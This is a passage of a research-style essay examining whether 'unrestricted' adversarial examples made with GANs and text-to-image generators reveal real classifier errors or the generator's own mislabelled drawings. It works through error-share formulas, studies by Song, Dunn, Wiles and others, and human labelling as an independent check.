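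People who build these attacks have raised the problem themselves. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, train a GAN to produce images that fool a classifier. They point out that the GAN could generate images of the attacker's target class instead of the requested class. In their 2020 paper on perturbing a generator's layers, Dunn and colleagues write that if an edit changes the true label, the classifier "might in fact be predicting the correct label". They also mention that, without a conditioning label, one could assume that the classifier's answer on the unedited image is correct. This would be circular, because the only evidence that the classifier is wrong about the edited image would be its own answer on the unedited one.

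A better generator would help, but a perfect one is unattainable. The ideal generator that Song and colleagues describe would produce every legitimate image of each class and nothing else. It would amount to a perfect classifier, because anyone could label a new photograph by checking which class the generator can produce it for. Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for perfectly aligned distances.

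### Proposing images and settling their labels

The objection doesn't apply to a generator that only proposes images. In Song and colleagues' experiments, people labelled the results, so a badly drawn digit wasted a little money but didn't count as a successful attack. The problem arises when researchers treat the conditioning label as the true label without having anyone check the images.

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, build this substitution into a definition. They use a separate generator $g_c$ for each class $c$, and call a classifier $f$ $\delta$-correct with respect to these generators if, for every class,

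$$\Pr_z\big[f(g_c(z))=c\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

This is circular only if a reader takes the classifier's rate of agreement with the generators for accuracy. Fijalkow and Gupta's own figures show the difference. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and could correctly recognise 96 of them, so Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that a classifier should score at least 96% to match human perception. All eight of their classifiers scored between 97.8% and 99.6%, so a classifier that agreed with people on every image would have ranked below all of them.

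The human sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between people and the best classifier. If people failed on only 0.36% of the digits, as the best classifier did, a sample of 100 digits would produce four or more failures about once in 2,000 tries. Some of the best classifier's score probably came from matching the generator's labels on digits that people couldn't read or read differently.

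The 2018 paper *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* defines "in-distribution robustness" as the distance from a generated image to the nearest image that the generator can produce and the classifier labels differently. This definition doesn't use the true label, so even a perfect classifier has a limited score if the generator covers several classes, because its label has to change somewhere between, for example, images of 3s and images of 8s.

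### How often the generator is at fault

Suppose that the generator draws the wrong class with probability $g$, and that the classifier errs on correctly drawn images with probability $r$. Suppose also that the classifier always rejects the conditioning label when the drawing is wrong. The share of apparent errors that are really the generator's is then

$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)\,r}.$$

The calculation for guided sampling with diffusion models had the same form. For example, a generator that produces the wrong class 1% of the time would produce 1,000 such images in a random sample of 100,000.

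| Classifier's error rate on correctly drawn images | Apparent errors | Generator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,900 | 9% |
| 2% | 2,980 | 34% |
| 0.5% | 1,495 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 91% |

The generator is equally good in every row, so its mistakes account for most of the errors in the last row only because the classifier makes so few.

Dunn and colleagues' 2019 study comes close to measuring this. As a baseline, they generated digits with a GAN that they had not tuned to fool any classifier, and kept those that Kolter and Wong's certified classifier misclassified. Crowd workers confirmed the conditioning label for 66% of these images but not for the other 34%. If the classifier misclassifies well-drawn generated digits as often as real ones (1.8% of the time), the formula gives a generator error rate of about 0.9%. A GAN that draws the correct digit more than 99% of the time can therefore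 account for a third of the classifier's apparent errors, though the workers may have mislabeled some of the images.

Newer generators also make errors that affect how a classifier's failure rate should be interpreted. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used the text-to-image model Imagen to look for errors in a standard ImageNet classifier. Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. The classifier failed on only 0.11% of the generated Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish, counting only confusions between distant classes. All three rates are below 1.45%, so Imagen must either draw these classes unusually well or make some mistakes that this way of counting doesn't catch. The 0.11% failure rate is therefore weak evidence about the classifier until someone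 measures how often Imagen gets Persian cats wrong.

### What a search does to the two error rates

An attacker searches for images instead of sampling them at random. Song and colleagues' search, for example, favors images that the classifier confidently assigns to the attacker's target class. That confidence rises if the classifier misclassifies a correctly generated image, but it rises just as much if the generator really produces an image of the target class. Other terms in the loss discourage the second outcome, but if the classifier is accurate, generating the target class may be the easiest way to raise its confidence.

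The smoothness of a good generator makes the drift hard to notice. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* notes that researchers often demonstrate this smoothness by moving along a straight line between two latent codes and checking that the images change gradually. When a search moves along such a line from one class towards another, the image does not change abruptly at the point where the true label changes.

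Dunn and colleagues' 2019 method changes the generator's weights instead of its codes, which makes the conflict between realism and fooling the classifier easy to observe. They add a reward for fooling the classifier to the GAN's ordinary loss, which rewards realistic images of the requested class. When they trained with both from the start, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that helped one goal hurt the other. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict, but the images still became visibly unrealistic as the share that fooled the classifier rose quickly to almost 100%. Dunn and colleagues warn that the correct label may change in such images. To address this, they applied the attack reward at only some training steps, chosen at random.

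With these precautions, optimisation did better than random sampling. Workers confirmed 80% of the apparent errors, up from 66% for untargeted attacks and 58% for targeted ones. This is possible because the ratio of generator errors to classifier errors is $g/((1-g)r)$, which a search lowers if it finds new classifier errors faster than it spoils drawings. For an ordinary classifier with no certificate, workers confirmed 90%. The unconfirmed share was twice as large for the certified classifier (20% against 10%), as one would expect if its real errors are harder to find.

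Less careful searches can produce many images that people don't recognise as the intended class. In Riccio and Tonella's audit, people still saw the intended digit in only 9% of the readable house numbers from one latent search. The recognition rate can also vary a lot between classes. Song and colleagues' labellers confirmed only about half of the images meant to be 1s.

### Changes the generator cannot make

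An equivalence set can also be too small. If the generator never produces a particular change that preserves the true label, an attack won't find the errors that change causes, training won't correct them, and a certificate won't cover them.

Wiles and colleagues found that their classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in real ImageNet test photographs, 17 to 145 times the rate on images generated by Imagen. They suggest that the generated images are more typical of their class. A developer who assumed that Imagen's images covered the full range of Persian cats would have thought the classifier nearly perfect at recognizing them.

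The search also depends on which images the generator tends to produce. An automatic procedure that described failures in words and fed the descriptions back to Imagen found that a green background raised the failure rate for Persian cats from 0.11% to 0.64%. It missed that snow raises the rate to 8.15%. Wiles and colleagues use this example to show that the procedure is likely to miss rare scenes. Other features appear too often in generated images. Perhaps one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but 9 of 100 generated crayfish pictures contained a blue one. Wiles and colleagues conclude that their approach can show that failures exist but "cannot prove their absence".

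A generative model can have the same gap when it is used to check images instead of generating them. The program DeepJanus redraws house numbers as black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like the photographs in SVHN. In Riccio and Tonella's audit, one VAE validator rejected all 100 of these images and the other rejected 99, but both human raters recognised a number in 46. Most of the 46 no longer showed the original digit, which made them poor adversarial examples, but they were still readable numbers.

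*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) gives three conditions that explain why generated training images can help. One is coverage, which means that the generator must have a nonzero probability of producing images from the true distribution. That may be enough for a theorem, but a variation with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear in an ordinary training run.

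### Errors that both networks share

The formula assumed that the classifier always rejects the conditioning label when the drawing is wrong. If it does so only with probability $a$, the generator's share of the apparent errors becomes

$$\frac{a\,g}{a\,g+(1-g)\,r}.$$

With $g=1\%$, $r=0.1\%$ and $a=0.5$, the share falls from 91% to 83%, but only because half of the wrong drawings now pass as correct answers. If the generator draws a 9 instead of the requested 4 and the classifier labels it a 4, the evaluation counts that label as correct.

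Generators and classifiers do sometimes make the same mistake. Dunn and colleagues' judges rejected 28% of the BigGAN pictures, and the classifier had given all of the rejected pictures the requested class. Shared training data is a likely cause, because two networks trained on the same mislabelled or unbalanced set of images can learn the same mistake. Song and colleagues trained their GAN on all the available images, including those used to train the classifiers.

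Their auxiliary classifier $c$ was meant to catch generated images that don't show the intended class, by making different mistakes from the target classifier. To do so, $c$ must also be independent of the generator, and it isn't, because the generator was trained to produce images that $c$ assigns to the intended class. This training tended to remove the wrong images that $c$ could detect and to leave those that it misclassified.

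The generative model's own probability scores don't expose a wrong label either. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) compares the log-likelihood of an image given the correct class with its log-likelihood given the most plausible wrong class. For a model with ten classes to be 99.999% sure of the right one, a gap of

$$\ln 10+\ln\frac{0.99999}{0.00001}\approx 14$$

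is enough (the paper gives about 6, which is the figure in base-10 logarithms). The log-likelihoods themselves run into the thousands and vary from image to image by far more than 14. An image with the wrong label therefore doesn't stand out as improbable, even to a model that could classify it correctly. This is a warning for Zhang and colleagues' proposal to let a learned distribution define semantic closeness, though a distribution trained around one image may behave differently.

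An attacker can also target the scores. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) argues that defences based on generative models have had disappointing results partly because these models are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack.

### The argument from dimensions

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to blame the classifier. In an appendix, they consider a random matrix $W$ with $k$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose entries are mutually independent and no larger than $K$ in size. If each input moves by at most $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change in the outputs satisfies

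$$\frac1n\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|W\Delta\|_1\ \le\ 4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{k\,(k\ln 2+\ln\frac1\delta)}{n}}+\epsilon Kk .$$

The bound is smaller for the generator because it has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. With 128 latent variables, 784 pixels, ten classes, $\epsilon=0.1$, $K=1$ and $\delta=1\%$, the bound is about 14 for the generator and 161 for the classifier. Song and colleagues infer that the generator is more robust, so when a small latent step produces a disagreement, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They call their assumptions relatively strong and say the extension to real, non-linear networks is "not rigorously proven".

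Independence is a poor description of a generator. If one latent variable turns a head, it moves all the edges of the face together.

More basically, the proposition's bound is looser than it needs to be. No entry of $W$ exceeds $K$ and no input moves by more than $\epsilon$, so no output can change by more than $\epsilon Kk$. This simpler limit doesn't require independence or depend on the number of outputs. The advantage that the proposition seems to give a network with many outputs comes from the extra term that loosens its bound. (If the entries also averaged zero, the $\epsilon Kk$ term would drop out and the number of outputs could matter, but the proposition doesn't assume this.) The simpler limit is still lower for the generator, at 12.8 against 78.4, but a lower limit on a network's changes doesn't prove that its actual changes are smaller.

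Even if the generator's pixels change less than the classifier's scores, the true label could change, because a small average change in the pixels can turn one digit into another, as the invariance-based examples showed. Ruling this out would require assuming that small pixel changes preserve the label, which is the assumption unrestricted attacks are meant to avoid. The argument also covers only the step from $z^0$ to $z$, so it doesn't apply to errors where the image generated at $z^0$ already shows the wrong class. Song and colleagues' human labels, which confirmed almost nine in ten of the untargeted images, support their conclusion much better than the proposition does.

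### Testing the generator itself

Another reply is to accept that the generator is fallible and measure how good it is. However, Wong and Kolter's two properties show whether a learned set includes real changes, but not whether it excludes images of another class. Mirman and colleagues' certificates show that a classifier's answer is stable along a path, but they don't show that the true label stays the same.

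Measuring the generator's error rate $g$ directly is more relevant but requires people to inspect many images. Suppose that $r$ is 0.1% and a researcher wants fewer than 10% of the apparent errors to be the generator's. By the formula, $g$ must then be below about 0.011%. To support that with 95% confidence, people would have to look at about 27,000 random images and find no mistakes. Even then, the result would apply to random codes and not to the unusual ones that a search selects.

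A second generator could reveal mistakes specific to the first. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate halves of a large collection of handwritten digits, with about 17,000 images of each digit per half, and found that every classifier scored about the same with both. They take this as evidence that the choice of generator matters little if the generator is good. But the GANs had the same design and were trained on the same kind of handwriting, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

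Changing the GAN's training data made a much larger difference. When Fijalkow and Gupta trained it on digits that they had also rotated, sheared and shifted, every classifier's score dropped by 1.6 to 6.1 points. On the original GAN, the best and worst classifiers were only 1.8 points apart. Since the human test covered only one generator, we can't tell how much of the drop came from classifier errors and how much from worse generated images.

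Evidence of a failure is more convincing when the failure can be reproduced with images from other sources. Wiles and colleagues found that putting a fly on a flower made their classifier about 500 times as likely to label the fly a bee, and that putting a crayfish in a net made it about 3,700 times as likely to classify the image as "chain-link fence". Both errors were still rare, at 0.72% and 1.73% of the generated images. They then tested the same descriptions with another generator, DALL·E 2, and with photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 images for each description.

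| Description | Wrong answer | DALL·E 2 images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Bee | 0 | 0 |
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 9 | 2 |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | 0 | 0 |
| Crayfish in a net | Chain-link fence | 4 | 4 |

The evidence from the photographs does not depend on the generator, but it rests on very few errors. If the net made no difference, all four fence errors would still fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time, and both bee errors would 25% of the time. This check also works only for failures that someone can describe, because nobody can search the web for the smooth, blotchy pattern that the Latent Transfer Attack adds, or for one particular latent code.

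In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) tested their method on faults they had planted. For instance, a classifier might tell castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. They report that perturbing a generator's layers exposed these faults and existing methods didn't. This shows that the approach can find real faults, but it doesn't show what share of the errors it reports are real.

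For that share, the 2021 paper relies on the 2020 experiments. Dunn and colleagues say that about 80% of the edited images kept their label and that the generator consistently produced the requested class. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 28% of unedited pictures that the judges rejected, although some judges may not have known the class. The 80% applies only to pictures that the judges had accepted before the edit. If both rates held in a test without human judges, only about 58% of the reported errors would involve a picture that people would accept both before and after the edit.

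### Norm balls also assume a label

A defender of latent-space methods can answer that ordinary robustness research also makes an unproved assumption. The 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues defines a "similarity constraint" as any limit on a change that guarantees the same correct output, whether the limit applies to pixels or to a generator's internal values. Neither kind of limit comes with a proof that it meets this definition.

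Some pixel-based work, such as *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, explicitly assumes that realistic images within the allowed perturbation of each other have the same label. This assumption can fail even for a tiny change. In one of Stutz and colleagues' toy datasets, moving a point from 0 to $\epsilon$ changes its most probable label, so the moved point isn't a proper adversarial example.

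The reply is correct, but the assumptions are not equally risky. An attacker who adds pixel noise to a labelled photograph starts with a label that people assigned, and only has to assume that the noise didn't change it. Someone who inverts the photograph first must also assume that the reconstruction kept the label. If the generator makes the picture from scratch, even the starting label is an assumption. A norm ball is also the same for everyone, and a researcher can shrink it until the assumption that the label stays the same is hard to doubt. A generator's set of images depends on the generator's training data and faults, and shrinking the set around a wrongly drawn digit doesn't correct the digit.

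*GREAT Score* (2023) defends the generator on different grounds, arguing that measuring robustness over the whole data distribution requires a generative model as a stand-in unless the true distribution is known. This is a fair reason to use one, since a fixed test set contains a limited number of images. But even if the generative model is necessary, it can still be wrong about the classes that matter.

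### Labels from outside

The most direct answer to the objection is to have people label a random sample of the attack's successes, because the evidence against the classifier then no longer comes from the generator. This also takes less work than certifying the generator. If 10% of the successes no longer fit their original label, a sample of 300 will estimate that share to within about 3.4 percentage points. The researcher doesn't need to know $g$, $r$ or how far their errors overlap, since the sample already reflects how the search affected all three.

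A sample of successful attacks can't reveal variations that the generator never produces, or images on which the classifier and generator make the same mistake, because neither would be among the successes. To find shared mistakes, people would also have to label some of the images on which the two networks agree.

Human labelling is harder to apply to training and certification. For training, a developer can ask people to label a sample of the pictures that the inner search returns, since the classifier learns from those. A certificate covers infinitely many codes, so no sample can establish that all of them keep the label. If people label 300 random images from the set and find no changed labels, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the set has changed labels. The certificate proves that the classifier answers $y$ for every image in the set, so the classifier is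 right on the whole set only if every image shows class $y$.
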